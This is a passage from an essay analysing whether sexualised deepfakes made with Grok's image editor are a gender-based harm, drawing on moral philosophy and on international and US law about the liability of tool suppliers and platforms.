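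The comparison also shows a limit of disparate-impact reasoning. An employer can bring its ratio up to four-fifths by hiring more women. But a developer whose editor harms 0.1 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women could equalise the rates by letting users harm four times as many men. This would not help any woman, because the main complaint of a woman harmed by the editor is that someone sexualised her picture without her consent.

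### Violence that "affects women disproportionately"

International law treats violence that affects women disproportionately as discrimination, even when it is not directed at them because they are women. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), a United Nations treaty of 1979, has no general provision on violence. In 1992 the committee that monitors it issued General Recommendation 19, which defines gender-based violence as violence directed against a woman because she is a woman "or that affects women disproportionately", and treats it as a form of discrimination. The Istanbul Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2011, put the same definition into a binding treaty.

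The word "or" makes this definition nearly the reverse of Feeney. An act can be gender-based because of its purpose, but a disproportionate effect on women is enough on its own. A man who puts women's faces into pornography for money, and would use men's faces if they sold as well, commits gender-based violence under this definition. The harm doesn't have to come from a public body or an employer, or involve anyone allocating anything. The Istanbul Convention requires states to take reasonable care to prevent and punish violence by private people. It counts psychological harm as violence, and in 2021 its expert body, GREVIO, made clear that it covers online abuse, including sexual deepfakes.

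So these treaties provide what Griggs lacks, a way to call the harm discriminatory when private users inflict it on people who applied for nothing. But they provide no judgment on the tool, because a disproportionate effect makes violence gender-based without making a nonviolent thing violent. Obscene letters sent mostly to women might count as gender-based violence, but the pens used to write them would not. A defender of neutrality can therefore accept the whole definition and still argue that Grok's users committed gender-based violence with a neutral instrument.

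The definition also has gaps. It sets no figure for "disproportionately", though a share of four-fifths would satisfy any ordinary reading. It covers only women, including girls, so a man whom strangers digitally undress has to rely on other laws. Sexual threats, which men report at least as often as women, would not qualify because of their effect, although a threat against a particular woman because she is a woman would still qualify. The treaties bind only the states that have joined them. The United States, where xAI is based, has not joined them; it signed CEDAW in 1980 but never ratified it. For companies, the Istanbul Convention goes no further than Article 17, which requires states to encourage the technology industry to set its own standards for preventing violence against women.

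## Whether harm is worse when it falls mostly on one group

The treaties treat violence that falls mostly on women as discrimination, but they do not explain why the distribution of a harm should matter as well as its size. To separate the two, suppose that two online services each harm 1,000 people in a population of a million, and that every victim suffers equally. The first service's victims come from the whole population, so everyone runs a risk of 0.1 per cent. The second service's victims all come from one group of 100,000, who run a risk of 1 per cent, while the other 900,000 people run none. Is the second service worse?

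### Four answers

A utilitarian judges an outcome by the total wellbeing in it. Suppose everyone has a wellbeing of 100 and becoming a victim lowers it by 10. Each service then reduces total wellbeing by 10,000, so a utilitarian judges the services equally bad.

A prioritarian also adds up wellbeing, but gives more weight to the losses of people who are worse off. If everyone starts at 100, the services still tie, because each leaves 1,000 people at 90 and the rest at 100. Suppose instead that the group's members start at 80, and that the prioritarian counts each person's wellbeing as its square root, which is one simple way to give priority. A fall from 100 to 90 then counts as 0.51 and a fall from 80 to 70 as 0.58. All of the second service's victims belong to the group, compared with a tenth of the first's, so the second service comes out about 11 per cent worse. But if the group had started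 at 120, the second service would be better. Prioritarians thus have no special reason to worry about sexual deepfakes of film stars or government ministers, who are well off in most respects.

An egalitarian thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, but has to decide whether to compare individuals' outcomes or groups' risks. If we compare outcomes, the two services tie again, because each harms 1,000 people and leaves 999,000 unharmed, but if we compare risks, the second service is clearly worse. Harming another 9,000 people outside the group would remove this inequality in risk, though, and an egalitarian has to call that an improvement in one respect.

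A more persuasive egalitarian complaint is about who bears the risk that comes with a benefit. If all million people enjoy the second service, 900,000 of them face no risk and the other 100,000 face all of it. Grok fits this description fairly well, since most people who asked it for images appear to be men and most of the targets Fontana and colleagues found were women.

The fourth answer comes from people who think the wrong lies in reinforcing a group's low status, so they need to know who the 100,000 are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows Richard Arneson's example of discrimination against people born in pink hospitals. If the second service's victims were all born in pink hospitals and nobody noticed, the harm would not lower anyone's standing, but it might if they were all women. In Moreau's account, a subordinate group has less power than others, people do not take its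 members' complaints seriously, and stereotypes attribute bad qualities to them.

In interviews for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), participants expected people to presume that a woman in a fake picture was guilty. One said that everyone would think a girl "must be 'bad'", but would say of a boy, "he is just a boy, let it go!" Another could not imagine how she would raise the subject with her parents. George (2024), writing on defamation law, argues that knowing a deepfake is fake does little to undo the damage to a reputation.

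These interviews also give the utilitarian a reason to think the second service worse, since the victims no longer suffer equally. The participant who talked about the boy thought the effect on a girl's life was "a hundred times worse". Girls and women will not suffer more everywhere. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed with an explicit, private or control image of an invented politician. The explicit images lowered the politicians' ratings and the share of participants who would vote for them, and they hurt male politicians more than female ones. Whether men or women lose more from such an image seems to depend on the society and the kind of loss.

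### Fear and withdrawal

So far only victims have counted, but a service can also change the lives of people it has not yet harmed, and all four views can count this. Which service does more of this depends on how people respond to risk. The second service's risk is ten times as high but falls on a tenth as many people, so if fear rises in proportion to risk, the total fear is the same. The second service is worse if people ignore a risk of 0.1 per cent but rearrange their lives around one of 1 per cent. If a tenth of the group stopped posting photographs, that would be 10,000 people, ten times the number of victims. The first service is worse if any risk at all frightens people, because it frightens a million of them.

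The best evidence on people who have not yet been targeted comes from teenagers. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American children's media organisation. Two-thirds were concerned that someone might put them in AI-generated sexual content without their consent. Many of those concerned had made their accounts private or posted fewer photographs, and nearly one in ten had deleted an account, which would be about 6 per cent of all teenagers.

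Girls worried more than boys. But even if every girl was concerned, about a third of the boys must have been too, so fear does not match risk very closely. Teenagers also make accounts private for other reasons, and a single survey cannot show how many would have done so anyway.

The largest recent source on women in public life is *Tipping Point*, a report for UN Women by Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 641 women in 119 countries, mostly journalists, activists and writers, between August and November 2025. Because of online violence, 41 per cent censored themselves on social media and 19 per cent did so at work. Among journalists, 45 per cent censored themselves on social media, compared with 30 per cent in a similar survey in 2020.

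These figures are often too broad for this question. Only 6 per cent of the women had been the subject of deepfakes or other manipulated images, so even if all of them censored themselves, they would account for at most about a seventh of the 41 per cent. The women also reported how they had reacted to violence they had experienced, so their answers cover targets but not bystanders. Posetti and colleagues recruited through professional networks and warn that the results cannot be generalised. The 2020 and 2025 samples contained different journalists, so some of the rise may come from who chose to answer. Although 210 men took part, the published figures on withdrawal cover only women.

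A study of Brazil's 2022 election comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it followed the same candidates for eleven months. According to the Technical University of Munich, candidates tweeted less after weeks in which they had received more misogynistic abuse. Abuse may have silenced them, but the drop could also have happened without it. Candidates probably attract the most abuse in the weeks when they tweet most, and most people tweet less after an unusually busy week. The study also covers misogynistic attacks in general, not just sexualised pictures.

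In the American experiment, by contrast, researchers found no evidence that seeing an explicit deepfake of a politician reduced participants' own political ambition. One look at an invented politician is very little exposure, and probably few participants had ever thought of standing for office. Still, the result counts against the idea that merely seeing such pictures puts people off politics.

The effect on the targets is clearer from victims' accounts. Fowler mentions a student in Iowa, one of about 50 whom boys had targeted with an undressing website. She found the boys' glances in the corridors so disturbing that she eventually began attending school online. In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer in Cardiff whom users had digitally undressed with Grok, described a "desire to hide myself". She added that rage had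 since largely replaced the fear, so a survey might record her as silenced or outspoken depending on when she took it.

If women do withdraw, the harm spreads beyond the targeted group. An article from EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, draws on preliminary data about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and argues that sexual deepfakes distort who takes part in public debate. In the thought experiment, the 900,000 people who run no risk might still lose a good representative.

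### Repeated harm

Concentrating harm on one group also makes it more likely that the same person is harmed more than once. Suppose both services run for ten years in an unchanging population, and each year's victims are drawn at random, regardless of who was harmed before. Each service causes 10,000 harms in total, but the first harms about 45 people more than once and the second about 430.

Whether this makes the second service worse depends on how harms add up. A second fake picture might hurt someone less than the first if the damage to her reputation is already done, or more if she can no longer treat the first as a freak event. It seems more common for the second to hurt more. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an article on sex workers and sexual deepfakes, describes a woman called Julie who began to have intrusive thoughts after someone targeted her with many fake nudes. Real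 abusers also return to the same person, whereas the example picks victims at random. Nobody knows how much repeated targeting adds to the harm done with image editors.

### The pervert's dilemma

Fear and repetition give every view a reason to care about concentration, but some people think there is a further wrong that would remain without them. To look for it, one needs a case with no bad effects. Carl Öhman constructed one in 2020, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) discusses it. A man makes a pornographic deepfake from a woman's public photographs, using technology which guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman calls the resulting puzzle the pervert's dilemma:

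1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. If the person can never find out and the deepfake can never spread, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Öhman rejects some simple ways to resolve the conflict. He argues that the extra effort a deepfake takes does not make it worse than a fantasy, because an elaborate fantasy is no worse than a simple one and people would still object to a deepfake that took one click. He also cannot see why it should matter that a deepfake exists as a file if nobody can share it.

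Öhman draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea that the answer to a question depends on which facts are relevant to it. If a hospital becomes a school, whether it is still the same building depends on whether someone wants directions or needs a doctor. Öhman thinks a deepfake seems no worse than a fantasy only when it is described as one person making a picture of another, which leaves out the facts that matter. Men make these pictures, mostly of women, and together the pictures help reduce women to sexual objects. He concludes that the practice as a whole is wrong, even if each private picture is harmless. For the same reason, a deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse to him than one of George W. Bush.

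Öhman's theory gives an unusual answer to DogeDesigner's pen. He imagines a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and then destroys the drawings. Öhman does not condemn this because, as far as he knows, it is not a common practice that keeps women down. He might condemn it in a society where it was. On his theory, a pen and an image editor can both work on anyone and still deserve different verdicts because of what people generally do with them.

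His verdict therefore depends on facts that could turn out otherwise. He has to hold that fantasies are much less gendered than deepfakes, and he cites a study in which men thought about sex about 19 times a day and women about 10. He admits that the comparison with deepfakes still needs statistical confirmation. The surveys in which men report altered sexual images as often as women, or more often, are also a problem for his view, at least for pictures made among friends and partners.

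### What the private picture does to the person in it

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, objects that the theory explains why deepfakes are bad for women, but not why the deepfake itself is wrong. Kirkpatrick suspects most people would think that a secret deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual Western man wrongs him too. Women's oppression cannot be the reason it does.

Kirkpatrick's alternative starts from wrongs that do no damage, such as some trespasses. Suppose you owe someone £50 and are about to pay, but he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself the £50. He has taken only what you owed, yet he has wronged you, because only you had the right to authorise the payment. Likewise, people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate performances they never gave. This account covers men and women equally. But it relies on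 the intuition that a secret deepfake is wrong, and Kirkpatrick concedes that there is a stalemate with people who see it as a fantasy aided by technology.

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, makes the related complaint that arguments about harm to women as a group do not explain the grievance of the woman in the picture, and that they depend on showing that pornography causes harm, which researchers have found very difficult. Benn argues that making a pornographic image of somebody requires that person's consent, even if the image is a doctored photograph. An image can be of someone because she is recognisable in it or because it derives from a photograph of her, so a woman whose body appears under another woman's face may also have a claim. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) calls pictures that fuse parts of several women "frankenporn", and argues that they create pliable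 characters who cannot consent to anything.

If the wrong is only a lack of consent or authority, the two services are equally wrong, because each wrongs 1,000 people. But these accounts are compatible with Öhman's. Benn is sympathetic to the arguments about group harm, and Kirkpatrick thinks Öhman is probably right about most deepfake pornography that actually exists. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise places the main harm in making and circulating the pictures without consent, and sees them as a mechanism of power over women. The most plausible way to combine these views is that every victim has the same complaint about consent, and that many such acts against women also affect women's standing.

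It is less clear that this second part is a wrong beyond its effects. If low standing consists of people taking women less seriously and women withdrawing from public life, the utilitarian has already counted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a wrong without bad effects is an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She finds a better-paid job and nobody ever learns his motive. Many people still think he wronged her, but his attitude seems to be what makes it wrong. An abuser who picks women to degrade them has a similar attitude, but a developer with no such purpose does not. So any extra wrong is easier to attribute to users than to developers. Developers mainly have to consider the effects, which are much easier to establish for Grok than for Öhman's secret picture because Grok published its edits under the women's own posts.

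### Doubts about counting by group

The most common objection is that nearly every tool affects some groups more than others. Power tools injure mostly men and high heels mostly women, and few people see an injustice in either. The best reply is that those people are hurt by a product they chose to use, whereas the woman in an edited photograph may never have used the editing tool. This reply doesn't cover every case, since pedestrians do not choose the cars that hit them, and old people are more likely than young ones to die when hit. But that is a reason to take uneven harm to pedestrians seriously too, and car designers can reduce it.

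A cleverer objection is that any set of victims can be described as a group. With enough traits to search through, a researcher will find one that most of the first service's 1,000 victims share. If the researcher tests 100 irrelevant traits at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five will look significant by chance. Naming the group in advance and checking whether membership predicts next month's victims partly solves this problem. Being a woman passes this test for Grok, but a trait that matched earlier victims only by chance presumably would not.

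Some philosophers add that a trait must be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat each other in many parts of life. This condition makes sense for the argument about status but is too strict for the argument about fear. The girls at one school in Iowa are not a salient group in this sense, but they had good reason to be afraid once they knew that boys there were using an undressing website.

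Emphasising women may also slight the men whom the same tools harm. Öhman's remark that mockery of rich and powerful men is not a societal problem does not answer this objection, because many male victims are neither rich nor powerful. A defender of the status view can reply that a man has the same complaint about consent, and that a picture of a woman does additional damage to others. But if a developer could prevent only one of two otherwise identical pictures, the status view implies that the developer should always prevent the one of the woman. I doubt many male victims would accept that, and it is hard to justify letting this preference outweigh a difference in how badly the two people suffer. The preference is easier to defend as a tie-breaker, and a safeguard that covers everyone avoids the choice.

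The strongest objection is the utilitarian one, that preventing the most harm will usually protect the targeted group anyway. If four in five victims are women, a filter that stops half of all abusive edits will mostly help women, even if nobody counts how many victims are women. This works because women are numerous as well as at higher risk, and it fails for small groups. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 5 per cent risk and a million others each face a 0.1 per cent risk. The small group has 50 victims and the large one 1,000, so a developer who wants the largest reduction will work on the large group first, although each member of the small group is 50 times as likely to be harmed. Women in hijabs could be in this position, since edits to their religious clothing were only a small part of Grok's output.

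The objection also assumes that the developer has counted all the harm. A tally of abusive pictures leaves out the girl who deletes her account because of what happened to a classmate. To include her, the developer has to ask which groups of people expect to be targeted next.

### Tracking tags

Other tools besides image editors raise this problem. Ms. Magazine's *The Digital War on Women* puts sexual deepfakes alongside stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone else's phone. Stalkerware resembles an undressing app because it is designed to work in secret. A closer parallel to a general-purpose editor is the tracking tag, a coin-sized device that people attach to keys or luggage. Nearby phones pick up its signal and pass its location to the owner, and this works just as well when the owner has hidden the tag in another person's coat.

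Makers of tracking tags can have a phone warn its user that an unknown tag is travelling with them, but the warning also tells a thief that there is a tag in the stolen bag. Suppose that theft falls on everyone about equally and that stalkers mostly follow women, often their partners or former partners. A utilitarian can favour the warning simply because being stalked is far worse than losing a bag. The case is stronger because stalking falls mostly on women, since it is repeated by nature and frightens other women who hear about it, but the case would hold even if stalking fell on everyone equally.

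The concentration of harm matters more for how the warning should work. When Apple launched its AirTag in 2021, a tag made a noise after three days away from its owner. That might expose a stranger who had hidden one in a car. It was nearly useless against a man who lived with the woman he was tracking, because the three days started again whenever he came home. A designer who thought only of the average victim could easily miss this problem.

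The early AirTag had a second imbalance, unrelated to sex. iPhones warned their users about unknown tags and Android phones did not, so a victim's protection depended on which phone she could afford or preferred. A prioritarian would object to that even if stalkers chose their victims at random. In 2024, Apple and Google introduced a shared system that warns people with either kind of phone, whatever their sex, when an unknown tag is following them.

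## Who answers for harm that users choose to do

Step 3 of the neutrality argument attributes any wrong to the users who choose the targets. If that is right, a developer can accept that the harm is grave and falls mostly on women, and still reply that the complaint should be directed at the users. X has claimed slightly less, since assigning users "primary responsibility" leaves room for someone else to bear secondary responsibility. To show that the company bears none, a defender needs a reason why a user's free choice should clear everyone who acted earlier.

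### The person who chooses last

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of the usual reason for holding the user responsible, rather than the provider, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that if one person creates an opportunity and another freely and deliberately uses it to do harm, the second person is an intervening agent, and the harm is that person's doing. If a hardware shop sells a hammer and the buyer attacks a neighbour with it, the buyer caused the injury, even if he could not have managed it without the hammer. The principle lets people lend a car or teach chemistry without answering for everything others do with what they provide.

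People usually aren't liable for harm that others freely choose to do, but they can be if they had a duty to guard against it. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The thief chose freely, but the decorator had to pay because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

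Blaming one person more does not require blaming others less. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman (2021) calls the assumption that it does the "pie fallacy". A burglar is no less guilty because the police also catch the getaway driver. Likewise, showing that Grok's users behaved disgracefully does not show that xAI behaved well.

The order of events also differs from the hammer's. A shop sells a hammer before the buyer strikes with it, whereas a Grok user types a request before software on xAI's computers draws the picture and posts it. A defender can reply that the user still made the last choice, since software decides nothing, and that is true of a single picture on the first day. But xAI could have switched the feature off on any day afterwards. Reuters described the abuse on 2 January, and X first restricted the feature on 8 January, so the pictures made in between came after the company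 had been warned and had decided to carry on.

### Intended harm and foreseen harm

xAI has also said that it never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Intention matters a great deal in the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. According to the doctrine, people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. The standard example compares a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people living nearby, with a pilot who bombs the houses in order to terrify the survivors. Even if the same number die, most people think the pilot who aims at the houses does something worse.

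But the doctrine doesn't excuse every foreseen harm. The good the pilot achieves must be large enough to justify the deaths. Michael Walzer added in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the pilot must try to reduce them, even at some risk to himself. If he could have waited an hour for the street to empty but didn't, it is no defence that he wished nobody dead. For an image editor, the equivalent precaution is a safeguard, and a developer can't choose a sensible safeguard without knowing what users are likely to do and to whom. Someone who relies on the difference between intending and foreseeing has therefore given up step 4.

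It is also debatable whether the abuse was a side effect. A common test is whether the plan would have failed without it. If xAI's plan was to gain attention and subscribers through Grok's edit button, the abuse was a side effect, because the button would still have brought both if users had asked only for party hats. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, who sued in November, describes a different plan. In OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Jones says xAI removed the usual safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to push a lagging product, so the weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature".

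If Jones is right, sexual pictures were part of the plan, but that doesn't mean xAI wanted pictures of women who had refused, since pictures of invented adults would have served the same purpose. The stronger charge is that the company knew what would happen, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports an allegation that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls in particular.

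Knowledge of misuse can be more or less specific. A hardware shop knows that someone will eventually misuse a hammer. Before release, xAI could have predicted only which groups would be harmed most. Once the requests began, it could see which accounts were making them and whose photographs they were using.

### How complicit a supplier is

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the wrong is, what the helper knew, how much the help contributed and whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. When the helper is a company, people also tend to ask how easily it could have prevented the harm and whether it profited.

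A hardware shop bears little blame if a customer uses a hammer it sold to attack someone. The shop knows only that misuse happens, the customer could have bought a hammer elsewhere, and preventing attacks would mean interrogating every customer. But if a customer says he wants the hammer to attack his wife, the shop becomes complicit by selling it, even though it sells the same hammer to everybody.

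American criminal law has a similar contrast. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court cleared suppliers of conspiring with illegal distillers who had bought their sugar, yeast and cans, although some of the suppliers knew about the distilling. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Morphine is more dangerous than sugar, and the size of the orders showed that the doctor wasn't buying it only for his patients.

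Suppose a landlord learns that one tenant is harassing another. He didn't cause the harassment, but he knows both people, can warn or evict the harasser, and collects rent from both. American appeals courts disagree about whether he has to act. In *Wetzel v. Glen St. Andrew Living Community* (2018), a court in Chicago let Marsha Wetzel sue her retirement home, where other residents had abused her for months because she was a lesbian. She said the managers knew and did nothing effective. In *Francis v. Kings Park Manor* (2021), a court in New York rejected a similar claim by Donahue Francis, a Black tenant whose neighbour had subjected him to racist abuse. The majority thought a landlord normally has too little control over tenants to answer for their conduct. Renting to everyone on the same terms would not have answered either complaint, because both were about what the landlord did after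 learning of the abuse.

A company that runs an image editor and publishes the results has more control than either landlord:

| | Hardware shop | Landlord who knows of harassment | Company that runs the editor and publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Some buyer will misuse a tool | Who is harassing whom | The pattern in advance, then the accounts and targets |
| Contribution | One easily replaced tool | Housing for both people | Makes the picture and puts it in front of others |
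| Prevention | Would have to question every customer | Can warn or evict | Can refuse requests, suspend accounts or switch the feature off |
| Profit from the harm | Almost none | The harasser's rent | Attention and possibly subscriptions |

The operator's staff can't read every request from its millions of customers, but its software already processes them all, and the few heavy users behind much of the abuse stand out. Reuters found in early February, after the new restrictions, that Grok still produced sexualised images when users had stated that the subjects did not consent, as Claims Journal reports. Typing a warning to software differs from warning an employee, who may never see the message, but xAI designed the software to receive requests on its behalf and could have made it refuse after such a warning.

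Profit probably matters least. The shop makes money on the hammer too, and few people think that makes it responsible for an assault. Profit matters more when a company learns about abuse and then charges for the means of committing it. After X limited image features to paying users in January, abuse continued, and Virginia's lawyers say the change "simply made that generation profitable". A more charitable explanation is that paying users are easier to identify and punish. Under either explanation, a paywall is not a substitute for refusing the edit.

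The supplier's last excuse, that somebody else would have provided the tool, works only for users who would have gone elsewhere. Undressing apps were available before Grok's edit button, but the number of images Grok posted still rose about fourteenfold around the New Year. Most of the people responsible would probably not have uploaded the photographs to a paid website instead.

Programmers who built the earlier tools also made this excuse. Widder, Nafus, Dabbish and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for 'Ethical AI' in Open Source*, interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project, whose code anyone could download and change. The contributors tended to distinguish harms caused by how they had written the software, for which they accepted some responsibility, from harms caused by how others used it. They pointed to the freedom that open-source licences give users,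 and argued that the technology would spread with or without them. But they still had some influence, for example in choosing whom to help in the project's discussion channels.

Programmers who released their code could not see what strangers did with the copies, and could not take them back. xAI has user accounts and records of requests, and can switch its tool off, so it has a much weaker excuse for harm that its users do.

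### Video recorders, file sharing and internet connections

American judges have argued over suppliers' responsibility for decades, mostly in copyright cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorders to copy films and programmes from television. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. The majority held that selling a copying machine does not make the seller responsible for illegal copying if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered lawful. Sony surely knew that some customers would break the law, but it had no contact with them after the sale.

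A defender of Grok can use the first part of this reasoning, since an image editor has many lawful uses. The part about having no contact with users after the sale is harder to apply, because xAI handles every request.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, even if the product has lawful uses. Grokster, which is unrelated to Grok, gave away software that let people swap files directly between their computers, mostly music and films they had no right to copy. The evidence against it included its efforts to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for piracy, and its failure to develop any filter. The justices added in a footnote that failing to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent. For Grok,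 missing safeguards would therefore count for more alongside marketing that invited abuse. The "spicy" marketing gives the critic some support, but it invited users to make sexual images, not specifically to undress strangers.

Knowledge was the central issue in *Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices over about two years, identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, and a jury awarded the record companies a billion dollars. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, which requires either encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers after learning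 that they infringe does not make it liable. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had unnecessarily closed off other routes to liability.

Cox is the best recent precedent for the claim that knowing about users' wrongs does not make a supplier responsible. But it concerned copyright law and a company that carried data between other people's computers and did not create the songs they shared.

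### Neutral tools and indifferent algorithms

The phrase "neutral tools" comes up often in cases about Section 230, a provision Congress passed in 1996. Under it, online services are not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information that the service is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

The leading case on the limits of a website's immunity for what its users post is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site, which matched people seeking flatmates, made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus what they wanted in a flatmate. It used the answers to decide which listings people saw. Housing campaigners said this broke anti-discrimination law. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the site had no immunity for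 the compulsory questions or the searches based on them, because it had contributed materially to what was allegedly illegal. It did have immunity for an open box in which users could write whatever they liked. The court said that giving people neutral tools that they may use for illegal searches does not count as developing the content.

The ruling denied the website immunity, but it decided only that the campaigners could sue. In 2012, the same court held that the housing law didn't cover the choice of flatmates, so the website won the case.

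In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered equal treatment more directly. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, whom an Islamic State gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for helping the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, noting that the recommendation algorithms were "agnostic as to the nature of the content". The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services, but they didn't give it special treatment or consciously take part in the attack. The justices compared them to telephone companies, which aren't guilty of the crimes that people arrange by phone.

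The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico argued that American manufacturers were helping drug cartels by supplying dealers known to sell to traffickers. A federal law protects gun makers from most such suits but makes an exception for some knowing violations of the law. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Mexico's complaint did not fit the exception. Mexico accused the manufacturers of supplying suspect dealers along with all the others and of doing too little to stop bad sales, but it did not identify particular illegal sales that they had set out to assist. Under the ruling, indifference is not aiding and abetting, even when a company knows that some of its products will end up with criminals.

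In both cases, equal treatment of users was evidence about intent. Because the platforms handled every post in the same way, they did not look like supporters of the Islamic State, as they would have if they had singled it out for promotion. Neither court held that a tool that treats its users alike also treats the people those users harm alike. Neither needed to, because the victims had not complained of discrimination.

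### Knowing indifference in a school

American law is stricter when the defendant runs a school. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), LaShonda Davis, who was about ten, endured months of sexual harassment from a boy in her class in Georgia. She and her mother complained repeatedly. According to the lawsuit, the school did not discipline him and took more than three months to let her change seats. The boy later pleaded guilty to sexual battery.

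In Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a school receiving federal money can be liable for harassment by a pupil under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. The school must know about the harassment and respond with deliberate indifference, that is, in a clearly unreasonable way. It must also have substantial control over both the harasser and the setting, and the harassment must be severe enough to deny the victim equal access to education. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone at the school wanted the victim to suffer.

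| Case | Defendant | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Sony (1984) | Maker of video recorders, not liable | Lawful uses; general knowledge of illegal ones was not enough |
| Davis (1999) | School board, could be liable | Knowledge, with control over the harasser |
| Grokster (2005) | File-sharing companies, could be liable | Intent to promote illegal use |
| Roommates.com (2008) | Website, immune only in part | Equal treatment: the open box served any message, the menus did not |
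| Taamneh (2023) | Social media companies, not liable | Equal treatment of users, as evidence that they did not mean to help |
| Smith & Wesson (2025) | Gun makers, not liable | Knowledge and indifference were not enough |
| Cox (2026) | Internet provider, not liable | Knowledge was not enough, even of particular customers |

Title IX does not apply to X, but the reasons behind Davis fit it rather well. X can suspend a harasser's account and controls the network where the harassment happens, and xAI supplies the means. Some women also say they complained directly. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says she asked publicly and privately for sexualised pictures of her to be removed and that xAI failed to remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

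xAI could answer that it was not indifferent. In a court filing quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), it says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Those numbers are large, but the reports concern children and don't show what xAI did when an adult woman complained about a bikini image. xAI added wider restrictions in mid-January, about two weeks after the outcry began, and a judge might consider that quick compared with the response of LaShonda Davis's school. The pictures Reuters obtained in February make this defence harder.

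Davis also differs from the supplier cases because a school's responsibility depended partly on who the victims were. Congress wrote Title IX to stop sex discrimination, so a school had to answer for harassment partly because the harassment kept a girl from learning on equal terms.

### Whose content a generated picture is

Section 230 will protect xAI only if a picture from Grok counts as information that someone else provided. The user provided an instruction, often a few words long, and the photograph usually came from the woman who had posted it. The model generated the bare skin, the bikini and the lighting.

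Supporters of immunity can base a reasonable argument on Roommates.com. The court asked who contributed to the illegality, and the user demanded the sexualisation that makes a picture illegal. An editor that follows any instruction resembles the open comment box, since it adds nothing unlawful until somebody asks. Salvaggio notes that some people want Section 230 to cover generative AI, although the lawmakers who wrote it disagree.

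The comparison fails because a comment box only publishes words that the user wrote. If a user orders a defamatory article and a newspaper's staff write it, the newspaper is an author, however precise the order was. DiResta and Szóka conclude that Grok develops the content at least in part when it undresses someone, and so falls outside the immunity. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, saying that AI that writes poetry goes beyond selecting or sorting what other people have written and is not protected. He said this during argument, so it is not binding.

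The case against immunity is strongest when the model adds something that the user didn't request. In Roommates.com, the judges said that an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork has created the libel. Jess Asato says that xAI's lawyers admit in the London case that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details. Grok's Spicy preset is even closer to Roommates.com's menus, because xAI wrote the option and users only had to select it.

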